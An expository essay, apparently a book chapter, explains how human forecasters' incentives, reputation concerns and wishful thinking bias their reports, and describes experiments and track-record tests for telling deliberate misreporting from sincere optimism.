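No one scores most forecasts made at work. If the engineer wants as many testers as possible and faces no penalty for misreporting, she will give the highest number whatever she believes, and the manager will learn nothing from it. Economists call messages cheap talk when they carry no such penalty and can't be checked. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) deals with a milder conflict, in which the two sides want similar but not identical decisions.

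Suppose the manager wants to set a budget, on a scale from 0 to 1, equal to the probability of shipping, and the engineer wants it to be 0.1 higher. The manager knows this, and before hearing from the engineer she considers every probability equally likely. If she took the forecast at face value, the engineer would add 0.1 to his true estimate. If she subtracted 0.1, he would add 0.2. Without a score that penalizes larger lies more, he would respond to any larger correction with a larger exaggeration, so he cannot credibly communicate an exact number.

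She can communicate a category, such as whether the probability is below or above 0.3. The manager then sets the budget at the average of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. An engineer who believes exactly 0.3 would like a budget of 0.4, which is equally far from both. She prefers 0.15 if she believes less than 0.3 and 0.65 if she believes more, so she has no reason to lie about the category. Our engineer, who believes 0.6, says "above 0.3", and so would a colleague who believes 0.35. The colleague gets a larger budget than her ideal of 0.45, but her only alternative is 0.15, which is further from that ideal.

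When the engineer's and manager's preferences differ by 0.1, cheap talk can support at most two categories. A difference of 0.05 allows three, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47, and at 0.25 or more it conveys no information. Each category is wider than the one below it by four times the difference in preferences, so low forecasts from someone who wants a high budget are more precise than high ones. There is always an equilibrium in which the manager ignores everything the engineer says, and the theory doesn't predict which equilibrium will occur.

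The manager can learn much more when the forecast is scored. Under the quadratic reward, she could recover nearly every belief despite inflation of 0.1, but without any score, a disagreement of 0.1 leaves her with one yes-or-no answer.

### Wanting to look able

A forecaster may want clients to think well of her even if she doesn't care about the event or any decision that depends on it. This influence motive differs from the engineer's because it doesn't favor any particular forecast. An economist building a reputation is equally happy with a boom or a recession if her forecast makes her look well informed. Her errors don't have to be in one direction, so checking whether her forecasts are too high on average can miss them entirely.

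*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares a theory of reputation with a theory of contests. In the reputation theory, clients judge a forecaster's talent by comparing her forecast with what happened. If clients expect her to forecast honestly, she gains by moving her forecast towards what everyone expected beforehand.

Suppose the common view is that growth will be 2%, and an economist's own research points to 4%. She trusts the two equally, so her honest forecast is 3%. If she published that, clients who assume she is honest would infer that her research pointed to 4%, and would later judge it by how close growth came to 4%. But she expects growth of 3%, so she would rather they believed her research had pointed to 3%. An honest economist whose research pointed to 3% would forecast 2.5%, so she forecasts that instead.

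Ottaviani and Sørensen find that when clients understand this and interpret forecasts correctly, forecasts in equilibrium are no longer shaded, but they are imprecise, like the engineer's categories. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, reports a laboratory test in which people whose reputation depended on their reports told the truth more often when the state of the world was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. They were also more truthful when the evaluators assumed that everyone always told the truth.

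Clients can do better by choosing the test than by judging passively. Deb, Pai and Said (2018), in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, consider a politician who watches a forecaster through one election and decides whether to hire him for the next. Good forecasters receive more accurate information than bad ones, and both want the job. If the politician could see the raw information, she would look for consistency as well as accuracy, because good information contradicts itself less often. But she sees only what the forecaster reports, and anyone can repeat the same prediction every week, so rewarding consistency gives forecasters a reason to hide changes of mind.

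The best test with a fixed hiring rule is a single prediction at a well-chosen time, where the politician hires the forecaster if the prediction is right. The timing matters because good and bad forecasters both learn more as the election approaches. Suppose each independent poll points to the true winner 80% of the time for a good forecaster and 60% for a bad one, and each forecaster follows the majority of his polls. After one poll, they are right 80% and 60% of the time. After five, they are right 94% and 68% of the time, which is the widest gap. After a hundred or so, both are almost always right, so the test does very little to tell them apart.

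This test removes the reason to lie about which outcome is more likely, but it does not produce a probability. A forecaster who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure give the same answer. The result also requires that only two outcomes are possible. A client with a long enough horizon could screen forecasters better by making the hiring decision partly random.

A prize for the best score can also give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, who believe that an event has a 0.8 and a 0.9 chance of happening. If both report honestly, the one who believes 0.8 wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a probability of 0.2. If she instead reports anything above 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which raises her estimated chance of the prize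 to 0.8. Under the quadratic reward, a report of 0.95 would lower her expected score by only 0.0225.

Some competitors openly choose their forecasts to improve their chance of placing well. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict an American college basketball tournament. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the other contestants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish. This is bad for organisers who want accurate forecasts, because contestants distort their reports and spend effort studying each other. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed formula, without randomness, can make honesty strictly better than every alternative.

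Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest theory also predicts that forecasters differentiate themselves too much when only the winner gets a prize. Concern for reputation can draw forecasts towards the common view, while a prize can push them away from it, and a professional may face both incentives at once. For this reason, *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, competition and bias in a single model.

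### Stock analysts

A bank that helps a company sell its shares to the public usually also employs analysts who advise investors about those shares. The bank earns fees from companies that are pleased with its coverage, so its analysts receive something like the engineer's two payments. In a 1999 study of American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991, Roni Michaely and Kent Womack compared analysts at the lead banks with analysts at unaffiliated firms. In the month after the regulatory quiet period, the lead banks' analysts issued about 50% more buy recommendations than the unaffiliated analysts. The stocks they recommended also performed worse afterwards than the unaffiliated analysts' picks.

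The strongest innocent explanation is selection. A company is likely to choose a bank whose analysts already admire it, and those analysts would have been enthusiastic without any pressure. Selection can also explain the poor returns. If several honest analysts value a company and it hires the most enthusiastic analyst's bank, that analyst has probably overestimated the company. Analysts also choose which companies to follow. Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien found in 1997 that analysts tend to start covering companies they view favourably and drop those they don't, so published opinions will look too favourable on average even if each one is sincere.

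A simple comparison of the two groups therefore supports discounting affiliated recommendations, but it doesn't establish that anyone misreported. An investor can apply the discount without knowing whether anyone did, but a bank has to settle that question before deciding whether to discipline an analyst.

### Official growth and budget forecasts

Governments have an obvious motive to influence others with their forecasts. If the finance ministry forecasts strong growth, it can also forecast higher tax revenue, and the cabinet can avoid cutting spending or raising taxes. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, collected official forecasts from 33 countries. On average, the forecasts overestimated annual growth by 0.4 percentage points one year ahead, 1.1 points two years ahead and 1.8 points three years ahead. They overestimated the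 budget balance by 0.2%, 0.8% and 1.5% of GDP at the same horizons. For the United States and Britain, the three-year overestimate of the budget balance was about 3% of GDP.

One large shock can make an entire set of honest forecasts look optimistic, and these averages include the financial crisis that began in 2008, which surprised almost everyone. Frankel and Schreger (2016), in *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, therefore compared official forecasts with the average private forecast for the same country and year, made within two months of the official one. The private forecasters faced the same shocks but had much less reason to please a finance minister. In the table, a positive error means the forecast was too optimistic. Growth is in percentage points and the budget balance is in per cent of GDP.

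| Forecast | Average official error | Average private error | Official minus private (standard error) | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, one year ahead | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.16 (0.03) | 323 forecasts, 26 countries |
| Growth, two years ahead | 1.24 | 1.11 | 0.14 (0.05) | 278 forecasts, 23 countries |
| Budget balance, one year ahead | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.26 (0.08) | 123 forecasts, 12 countries |
| Budget balance, two years ahead | 1.06 | 0.58 | 0.48 (0.09) | 95 forecasts, 10 countries |

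Official forecasts were more optimistic than private ones in every row, and each difference is statistically clear. But private forecasters shared most of the over-optimism about growth. About a third of the error in official growth forecasts was specific to governments one year ahead, and about a ninth two years ahead. For one-year budget forecasts, the share was about three quarters. An evaluator who attributed the whole error in official growth forecasts to political interest would be blaming governments mainly for errors that private forecasters also made.

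Government forecasts around the European Union's deficit limit look more like strategy. The Stability and Growth Pact caps deficits at 3% of GDP, which gives governments a threshold to meet, like the manager's 0.65. Between 1999 and 2007, euro-area governments were very reluctant to forecast a deficit above the limit, unlike private forecasters. Frankel and Schreger had earlier found that euro countries were much less likely than others to forecast a breach but no less likely to commit one. In 2000, the Greek government forecast a deficit below 2% of GDP the next year, below 1% the year after and a surplus in the third year. The actual deficits were between 4% and 5%. The government kept predicting steady progress towards balance each year for a decade.

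The best alternative explanation is that a budget forecast is partly a plan. A government promises to reduce its deficit, publishes the figure it intends to reach, and then fails to control spending. Frankel notes that budget officials may know this will happen and set an ambitious target anyway, hoping for a better result. Private forecasters can assume that the promises will be broken. This explains much of the gap in budget forecasts, but it is less convincing for growth, which governments influence but do not set. Ministers may also sincerely believe that their policies will work better than outsiders expect. And a ministry usually finishes its forecast some time before publishing the budget, so the official figure may rest on older information than the private one.

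Later evidence shows that the direction of the bias can reverse. *Are official forecasts of output growth in the EU still biased?* (Cronin and McQuinn, 2020) found a pessimistic bias under the fiscal rules that the EU revised in the early 2010s. Canada had already shifted in a similar way, underestimating its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s and overestimating them from 1994 to 2004. Frankel suggests that the government may have wanted to reduce the risk of missing a balanced-budget target. A minister who expects criticism for missing a forecast has reason to make one that is easy to beat.

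Evidence from single countries is fragile. Frankel presents Chile, which moved its forecasting out of politicians' control in 2000, as a country that escaped the bias, because its forecasts made a year ahead underestimated growth by 0.8 points. But in Frankel and Schreger's later sample of 14 Chilean growth forecasts, the official error was 0.35 points on the optimistic side, against 0.09 for private forecasters. Anyone extending these comparisons should also check how each source defines the sign of an error. The European Commission's *Forecast Tracker*, which lets users calculate official errors from 2001 to 2024, subtracts the forecast from the outcome, so optimism about growth appears as a negative number.

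### Professional economists

Private economists' forecasts are a useful benchmark for government forecasts, but these economists have interests of their own. Aeimit Lakdawala and his colleagues studied nearly 40 years of the *Wall Street Journal*'s economic survey, which names its respondents, and linked the forecasters to their political affiliations. Republican-leaning economists tended to predict stronger growth under Republican presidents than Democratic-leaning economists did, and this optimism made their forecasts less accurate. They may have wanted to please an audience, but economists who join a party because they believe in its policies would also honestly expect those policies to work.

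Gemmi and Valchev (2026) argue in *Biased surveys* that professional forecasters exaggerate their real beliefs to stand out. An earlier version of the paper (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) gives detailed estimates from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 forecasters predict the American economy each quarter. The researchers tested whether two things a forecaster already knew could predict her error, meaning the outcome minus her forecast. These were how much she had just revised her own forecast and how far last quarter's average forecast had been above hers. If she had used both well and reported honestly, neither should predict her error.

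Both the forecaster's revision and the gap between the earlier average and her own forecast predicted her error. For growth in real GDP three quarters ahead, each point of upward revision was associated with an outcome 0.34 points lower relative to her forecast (standard error 0.12), which suggests that she had revised too far. Each point by which the earlier average exceeded her own forecast was associated with an outcome 0.57 points higher (standard error 0.08), which suggests that she had moved too little towards the others. The coefficient on the gap was positive and statistically clear for all 15 variables, ranging from 0.44 for unemployment to 0.93 for state and local government spending. The coefficient on the revision was negative for 13 variables and statistically clear for 12 of those.

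The contest theory predicts this, because a forecaster who wants to be right when others are wrong will give too much weight to what only she knows and too little to what everyone knows. A forecaster who overreacts to all news alike would not be expected to do this. One objection is that nobody can stand out in an anonymous survey. Gemmi and Valchev reply that respondents also publish forecasts under their own names and find it convenient to submit the same numbers to the survey, and they offer evidence that respondents do so.

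The strongest rival explanation is that forecasters honestly overrate their own information. An economist who trusts her own model too much will also revise too far in response to it and pay too little attention to her colleagues. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) defend this view in *Overconfidence in private information explains biases in professional forecasts*. Fisher, Melosi and Rast (2025) attribute errors in the same survey's long-run inflation forecasts to overconfidence and persistent bias, without assuming a strategic motive.

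To separate the explanations, Gemmi and Valchev ran the same test on the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts. Fed staff produce these for monetary policy meetings, and the Fed publishes them only after five years, so staff have little to gain from standing out. For most of the 11 variables, neither pattern appeared. For nominal GDP, the effect of the earlier average forecast was 0.75 in the professional survey and −0.03 at the Fed. The three exceptions were consumer prices, where the Fed's coefficient was 1.11, and the two measures of government spending.

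The comparison favours the strategic explanation but doesn't prove it. The Fed supplies only one series of forecasts, so the estimates for it are much less precise. For inflation measured by the GDP price index, the Fed's coefficient was 0.39 with a standard error of 0.37, which is compatible with both no effect and an effect as large as the professionals' 0.81. Several economists also work together on each Fed forecast, so their individual overconfidence may partly cancel out.

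In a second test, Gemmi and Valchev found that forecasters gave too little weight to both the latest published data and other people's forecasts, but neglected the forecasts more. Someone trying to stand out would do this, since she would use the average forecast to see what others predict and move away from it. But an overconfident economist might also trust official statistics more than her rivals' opinions.

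Which of these explanations is right affects how to read disagreement in a survey. If forecasters exaggerate to stand out, Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the forecasters' real beliefs differ by 20% to 80% less than their reports do. If forecasters are overconfident, the disagreement is real. The average forecast may be good in either case, because exaggerations in opposite directions largely cancel. In Gemmi and Valchev's model, strategic reporting makes the average 30% to 100% more precise than an average of honest beliefs would be. Witkowski and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result for contests, but add that more sophisticated ways of combining forecasts usually beat a simple average and can make better use of honest reports.

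## Telling wishful thinking from deliberate misreporting

Two engineers can give the same inflated forecast for different reasons. Suppose the evidence supports only a 0.43 chance that the product will ship on time, and both report 0.6. One believes the chance is 0.43 but inflates it to get more testers. The other has hoped for this launch for a year and now believes the chance is 0.6.

Under the quadratic reward with a maximum of $100, reporting 0.6 costs each engineer about $2.94 in expectation. The first engineer knowingly accepts this loss to get the testers. The second thinks she would lose $2.94 by lowering her forecast to 0.43. If the manager raises the maximum to $1,000, the first engineer has a stronger reason to lower her forecast to 0.43, but the second thinks doing so would cost her $29. A proper score therefore cannot by itself remove a bias that is already in the second engineer's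 belief.

The manager can deal with the first engineer by changing what she gains from the report or who sees it. The second engineer needs better evidence, feedback or another person's judgment, and it would be unfair to accuse her of lying.

### Optimism that has other causes

Supporters may expect their candidate to win for reasons other than wanting it, so their optimism alone does not establish desirability bias. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's expected their own candidate to win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, cite these figures and warn against reading them as proof of wishful thinking. The two groups may have heard different things about the candidates, and some voters may have come to favour Roosevelt because they expected him to win.

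An engineer who wants her product to launch may be optimistic for reasons other than wishful thinking. She may have seen test results that her manager hasn't. She may have joined the project because it looked likely to succeed, so that her expectation came before her wish. And if wanting the launch makes her work harder, she is right to raise her forecast.

Surveying the same people repeatedly can help show whether their preferences or their expectations changed first. Krizan, Miller and Johar (2010), in *Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, questioned uncommitted young voters four times in the month before the vote. Preferences shaped later expectations, but not the reverse. This is good evidence against a bandwagon effect in that group, but weaker evidence against differences in information, because a voter who starts to like a candidate may also start to read more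 favorable news about that candidate.

### How a wish could change a forecast

Krizan and Windschitl divide forecasting into searching for evidence, evaluating it and forming a response. A wish could bias any of these stages. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes two ways a wish could affect the last stage, which makes four mechanisms that predict different results.

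| Mechanism | What the engineer does | Where the bias should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Selective search | Looks for reasons why the product will ship, and stops when she has enough | When she chooses what to read, but much less when she gets a fixed file |
| Biased weighing | Gives good test results more weight than equally informative bad ones | In probabilities as well as yes-or-no predictions, even with a fixed file |
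| Lower threshold | Judges the evidence fairly but needs less of it to predict success | In yes-or-no predictions, but not in probabilities |
| Tilted guess | Guesses in the hopeful direction when the answer seems arbitrary | Mainly in yes-or-no predictions about chance events, especially near 50% |

The last two mechanisms don't necessarily change what the forecaster thinks the probability is. A manager who asks an engineer "Will it ship?" may get a hopeful answer, even if the engineer would have given a fair probability when asked for one.

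Wanting an outcome can also make people less optimistic about it. Of the nine possible mechanisms that Krizan and Windschitl describe, five could lower the forecast. An engineer might dwell on bad news because so much depends on the outcome, or expect the worst to protect herself from disappointment. So a low forecast from someone who wants success may be sincere rather than hedging.

### The laboratory evidence

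In the classic experiment, published in 1951, Rose Marks told children what proportion of each pack of cards had pictures, then asked whether they expected to draw a picture card. When the proportion was one in ten, almost half of the children expected a picture if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. Francis Irwin repeated the experiment with students in 1953 and found a much smaller difference. Across all the packs, they expected a picture 61% of the time when it would win them a point and 48% of the time when it would lose them one.

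Krizan and Windschitl combined the experiments in which researchers varied how desirable an outcome was. In games of chance, the odds that people predicted an outcome were 2.26 times as high when they wanted it (12 samples, 841 people). At that ratio, if 40% of people would predict an unwanted card, about 60% would predict the same card when they wanted it. But when researchers asked for a probability or a level of confidence, the average effect was practically zero, at 0.01 standard deviations (9 samples, 286 people).

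In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995), Bar-Hillel and Budescu showed people a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked for the probability of drawing one of the colours. People did not give higher estimates when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money.

Wishes may still affect probability estimates in other settings. Someone who knows that half the cards are marked can simply answer 50%, but an engineer has no such number to copy. For contests and other more realistic events, Krizan and Windschitl found that wishes had an average effect of 0.20 standard deviations (5 samples, 409 people). If engineers' forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.2, an effect of that size would shift them by 0.04. Individual results varied widely. In one experiment, students were too optimistic about a teammate's chances on easy trivia topics and too pessimistic on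 hard ones.

In a 1999 experiment, William Klein offered people $15 if a particular competitor won a ten-round contest. The prize raised their estimates of that competitor's chances only if they had already learned who won the first round. This supports biased weighing, because wishing seems to have affected the estimates only when people had some evidence to weigh.

Sceptics have another explanation for such results. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008), in *Predicting World Cup Results*, promised people money if a randomly chosen football team won, and those people rated the team's chances more highly than people promised money if its opponent won. In a follow-up study, the researchers drew attention to one team without offering money, and the estimates shifted by a similar amount. The money may have raised the estimates only by making people think about that team.

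Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed that high stakes excite people, who then mistake their excitement for a sign that the event is likely. This would make them overestimate the likelihood of events they fear as well as events they want. In 2016 Laura de Molière and Adam Harris tried and failed to replicate the effect of stakes on likelihood judgments.

Windschitl and colleagues attribute most of the card effect to biased guessing. They first checked that the experimenter's tone of voice was not causing it, since in earlier studies the person asking for the prediction knew which card would pay. In their version, 15 students made predictions for 30 packs, earning $0.25 for each correct prediction and gaining or losing $1 on some cards. A computer showed the values so that the experimenter did not know them, and the students still favoured the cards they wanted.

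More recent evidence suggests that guessing is not the whole explanation. In *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions*, Strueder, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 147 people to predict the colour of a square drawn at random from a two-colour grid. They analysed the answers with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold. People needed less evidence to predict the colour they wanted, and they more readily interpreted the grid as supporting it, so the same person can show both effects. But participants predicted a colour rather than giving probabilities, and separating the two effects depends on the model accurately describing how people decide.

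### Football fans

A prize of a few dollars may be too small to make anyone wish very hard. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) studied people who already cared, asking fans of American football to predict games in each week of the 2008 season. They analysed the 386 fans who completed at least 14 of the 17 surveys. These fans picked their favourite team to win about 69% of the time, although favourite teams won exactly half their games on average.

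Fans were 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team to win if it was their favourite. The difference was still 16 points after the researchers controlled for bookmakers' forecasts, each team's record and how well the fan knew the team. Fans were also more likely to predict a particular win the more they wanted it, by 5 points for a one-standard-deviation increase in desire.

Over four months, the fans' predictions for their favourite teams became more closely correlated with the results, but their optimistic bias was as strong at the end of the season as after four weeks. A fan can learn to tell her team's easy games from its hard ones and still be too hopeful about both.

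The fans may not have believed their predictions. The researchers paid each fan up to $3.50 a week, deducting $0.25 for each point of average error in the predicted margins. With about 14 games a week, changing one prediction from a three-point defeat to a three-point victory cost a fan at most about ten cents. A loyal fan might gladly pay that, although the $50 gift card for each week's best forecaster gave fans another reason to be accurate.

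Massey and colleagues reply that misreporting out of loyalty would have to follow a complicated pattern to produce their results, because the bias extended to teams that fans merely liked, changed from week to week and was largest in evenly matched games. The first two points have some force, but the third has less, because in an even game a loyal misprediction reduces expected accuracy least and a biased guess is most tempting.

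### Farmers and bakers

In *Wishful Thinking* (2011), Mayraz randomly assigned participants a stake in the outcome and varied the reward for accuracy. He recruited 145 Oxford students and excluded those studying economics, business or finance. Each student looked at 12 price charts and predicted a later price of wheat, which could range from £4,000 to £16,000. "Farmers" earned more if the price was high and "Bakers" earned more if it was low, typically £1 for every £1,000 of difference. Students earned a separate bonus for accuracy, based on a logarithmic score.

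Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than Bakers did, with a standard error of £123. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups had different information or had chosen their roles because of what they expected. Nobody used the forecasts to make a decision, so the students had nobody to persuade. Hedging would have narrowed the gap, because a risk-averse Farmer does better by predicting a low price.

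The £452 gap excludes 13 students who admitted afterwards that they had not always reported their best guess. Including them reduces the gap to £390, which implies that their predictions leaned, on balance, against their own stake, as hedgers' predictions would.

Some students may have misreported their beliefs because they enjoyed predicting a price that would make them richer. Mayraz varied the size of the bonus, which helps to test this. For beliefs of the kind he assumed, the cost of misreporting grows with the square of the shift, so someone who weighs a fixed pleasure against that cost should shift only a fifth as far when the bonus is five times as large. The gap was £298 with a maximum bonus of £1, so it should have fallen to about £60 with a maximum of £5, but it was £645. Mayraz used the test against a theory in which people choose comforting *beliefs* and balance the comfort against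 the cost of error, but the result counts equally against deliberate misreporting for pleasure.

The groups were small, with 68 students at the lowest bonus and 39 at the highest, so the apparent increase could easily be due to chance. A fivefold fall is much harder to reconcile with the data (p = 0.014 for the test across all three bonus levels).

The gap was also larger on the charts that students found most uncertain (£635) than on the others (£269). An evaluator should therefore expect more wishfulness about a new kind of product than about a routine release. There is weak evidence that students who thought financial prices were predictable had a larger gap than those who didn't, which is the opposite of what tilted guessing implies.

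These experiments make it reasonable to suspect sincere wishful thinking when the stake is strong and the evidence is unclear, but they don't provide a standard amount to subtract from a forecast. The gap between the farmers and bakers was under 4% of the price range, and nobody has shown how such a figure applies to a probability of shipping.

### Four tests an evaluator can run

A manager who wants to know whether an engineer is thinking wishfully or deliberately misreporting can change one condition at a time and see whether the forecast changes. The table shows what should happen if only one of these causes is present.

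| Test | Inflating the forecast to get testers | Sincere wishful belief | Hedging against a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the reward for accuracy | The forecast moves towards her belief | Little change, unless extra effort improves the belief | Little change while payments stay small |
| Hide the report from whoever assigns testers | The forecast falls to her belief | No change | No change |
| Give a random half of engineers a bonus for shipping | No difference if nobody acts on the forecasts | The half with the bonus reports higher | The half with the bonus reports lower |
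| Have a neutral person bet on the same evidence | The bet implies a lower probability than her report | The bet implies a lower probability than her report | The bet implies a higher probability than her report |

**Raising the reward** is easy but can mislead in both directions. The engineer in the earlier example believes the probability is 0.6 but needs to report 0.65 to keep her project going, which is worth $4 to her. Reporting 0.65 costs her 25 cents when the maximum reward is $100 and $1.25 when it is $500, so she gives the same report both times and looks sincere. Reporting 0.6 would pay her more only if the maximum exceeded $1,600.

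A forecast that falls when accuracy is rewarded may still have been sincere, because the reward may have led the engineer to look harder at the evidence. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann and colleagues, 2024) found that people were worse at recognising patterns that could bring them an electric shock or a loss of money. Higher rewards for accuracy reduced this bias only when effort could make the patterns clearer. Massey and colleagues also note that a fan offered a large reward might bet against her team to soften the pain of a defeat, which would look as if the reward had reduced her wishful thinking.

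**A private report** is the most direct way to separate what forecasters believe from what they say to influence a decision. The manager could have an outsider collect the forecasts, keep them sealed until she has assigned the testers, and pay for accuracy later. If sealed forecasts are lower than open ones, at least part of the difference is deliberate. If they are the same, the engineers may believe what they say, but they may also distrust the seal or want to be consistent with what they have already told colleagues. Asking one random group in private and another in public is therefore better than asking the same person twice.

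Assigning the stake at random rules out prior differences in information and reverse causation. A manager can randomly assign a bonus or decide by lot who works on which product, though she can't randomly assign careers. If engineers' forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, she needs about 63 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1. She could also add a group that studies the product closely without a bonus, to test whether attention alone raises forecasts.

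The timing of the assignment can also help distinguish wishful thinking from misreporting. In a 1995 experiment on legal bargaining, Linda Babcock and colleagues found that people playing plaintiffs and defendants disagreed much less about what a judge would award if they learned their role after reading the case. People who learn their stake after reading can still change what they report, but the stake can't have influenced what they looked for in the evidence. If the gap between engineers is large only when they know about the bonus before they study the product, the bias probably lies in how they gathered or weighed the evidence.

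**A bet by someone else** shows how a person with no stake in the outcome judges the evidence. The manager gives the project file to a colleague who doesn't care about the outcome, do business with the engineer or expect favours from her, and asks him to bet on the launch. If his bet implies a probability of 0.43 and she reports 0.6, she may be wishful, dishonest or better informed. The manager can then ask her to add what she knows to the file. If the colleague moves to 0.6, the added information may explain the difference. But if she adds only the good news, his estimate will be biased too, so someone else should choose what goes into the file.

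The engineer's own bet is less useful. Krizan and Windschitl point out that people may avoid betting against an outcome they want, for reasons unrelated to how likely they think it is.

If a test points to sincere wishfulness, the manager can't count on a quick exercise to remove it. Jason Rose and Olivia Aspiras reported in 2020 that briefly imagining the view of someone with different voting preferences weakened the link between people's preferences and their expectations in the 2016 American election. Smith, Windschitl and Crawley used a similar exercise for the 2020 election and found no effect (*Wishful thinking in the 2020 U.S. presidential election*, 2026).

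### When hope and hedging cancel out

An engineer can think wishfully and hedge at the same time. Suppose again that the evidence supports a probability of 0.43, or odds of 0.75. Hope doubles the odds to 1.5, so she believes 0.6. But a dollar is worth half as much to her after a launch as after a delay, so she halves the odds back to 0.75 and reports 0.43.

The engineer's forecasts match the evidence and agree with a neutral colleague's bet. Hiding the report doesn't change them, and neither does modestly increasing a small reward. A manager who runs only those tests will conclude that she is neutral. If the manager then pays her the same whether or not the product ships, she no longer has a financial reason to hedge. Her overly optimistic belief may take longer to change, so her forecast rises to 0.6 and becomes less accurate, although she is now reporting honestly.

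The same cancellation can occur in a randomised test. If hope raises the forecasts of engineers with a bonus by as much as hedging lowers them, the two groups will report the same average. The manager can check by paying some engineers in each group a flat fee for a private forecast. A flat fee removes the gain from hedging through the report, so a gap between the groups that appears only among those engineers suggests that hope and hedging were offsetting each other in the rest. It also removes the reward for care, so their forecasts will probably be noisier. An engineer may also still report a hopeful number because she finds it pleasing.

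## Testing a track record for signs of interest

A manager who can't run experiments on her engineers may still be able to compare their old forecasts with what happened. The comparison can show that forecasts lean towards the outcome an engineer wanted, but not why, because a hopeful engineer and a dishonest one can leave identical records.

### Comparing forecasts with frequencies

The simplest test subtracts the share of events that happened from the average forecast. Suppose an engineer made 200 independent forecasts averaging 0.65, and 55% of the events happened. The standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200), or about 0.035, so the gap of 0.10 is about 2.8 standard errors. If she had no bias, luck would produce a gap that large in about one record in 200. With only 50 forecasts, the standard error would be about 0.07 and the same gap would be about 1.4 standard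 errors, which luck would produce about one time in six.

An overall gap can come from a habit unrelated to the forecaster's stake, such as overestimating how often anything happens, so the manager should sort the questions by which answer the engineer wanted and calculate each group's gap. Suppose the engineer forecast 100 launches at her own firm and 100 at a rival, and was 0.10 too high on the first group and 0.10 too low on the second. Her overall gap is zero, but the two groups' gaps differ by 0.20. The standard error of that difference is about 0.07, so the evidence of a lean is again about 2.8 standard errors. If she had been 0.10 too high on both groups, the difference would be zero and her stake would be a poor explanation for her overestimates.

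A positive difference fits hope or a wish to influence a decision, and a negative one fits hedging. A difference of zero may mean that hope and hedging cancelled out. Before the results come in, the manager also needs to write down which answer each engineer wants, because it is easy to find a motive for an error afterwards.

An evaluator can detect only large biases in a small track record. An 80% chance of detecting a bias at the 5% significance level takes about 50 independent forecasts for a bias of 0.20, about 195 for 0.10 and about 780 for 0.05. For an engineer who has shipped only a dozen products, the bias would have to be about 0.40 to give the same chance of detection.

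### Fitting a line

An average hides errors that change with the forecast. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, gave their names to a regression that looks for them by fitting a line:

outcome = a + b × forecast

For yes-or-no events the outcome is 1 or 0, so the line estimates how often events happened at each level of forecast. An unbiased record has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1, and the usual test checks both at once. If an engineer adds 0.1 to every forecast, the intercept becomes −0.1 and the slope stays at 1. If she instead pushes her forecasts away from 0.5, the slope falls below 1, and if she moves them halfway towards 0.5, it rises to 2.

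The intercept is easy to misread because it is the height of the line at a forecast of zero, so it changes with the slope. The engineer who moves every forecast halfway towards 0.5 has an intercept of −0.5, although her average forecast may be right. If 0.5 is subtracted from every forecast and every outcome before the line is fitted, the intercept measures the lean at a forecast of 0.5 instead.

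A slope below 1 is weak evidence of interest, because it could come from exaggerating to stand out, from sincere overconfidence, or from noisy estimates. To test whether the engineer's stake affects her forecasts, the manager can add a third term to the regression, equal to 1 when she wanted the event and 0 when she didn't. For the engineer with 100 launches on each side, the coefficient on that term would be −0.2, meaning that at the same forecast, the events she wanted happened 20 percentage points less often than the others.

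Economic forecasts often fail the basic test. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) applied it to American surveys conducted since 1968 and found very unfavourable results for inflation forecasts but much better ones for several other variables. In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) studied 108 members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters who had each predicted nominal output growth for at least 20 quarters. The test rejected unbiasedness at the 5% level for 29 of them, compared with about five expected by chance. Ninety of the 108 predicted too little growth on average.

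### Estimating what an error costs the forecaster

Those economists may have been giving a different kind of number from the one the test assumes. If overestimating growth would embarrass an economist more than underestimating it, she does best by forecasting a little low. *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2002) assumes that a forecaster picks the best number given how bad each possible error would be for her. It then uses her actual errors to estimate how much worse it is for her to miss in one direction than the other. The method applies to forecasts of quantities, such as weeks or sales, rather than probabilities.

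In its simplest version, each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast costs α, and each unit by which it falls short costs 1 − α. Raising the forecast slightly adds to the cost when the outcome is lower and reduces it when the outcome is higher. These effects balance at the forecast f for which

probability that the outcome is below f = α

Suppose an engineer thinks a job will take between 10 and 20 weeks, with every length equally likely, and running a week over her forecast is three times as bad for her as finishing a week early. Then α is 0.75, and her best forecast is 17.5 weeks, although the average is 15.

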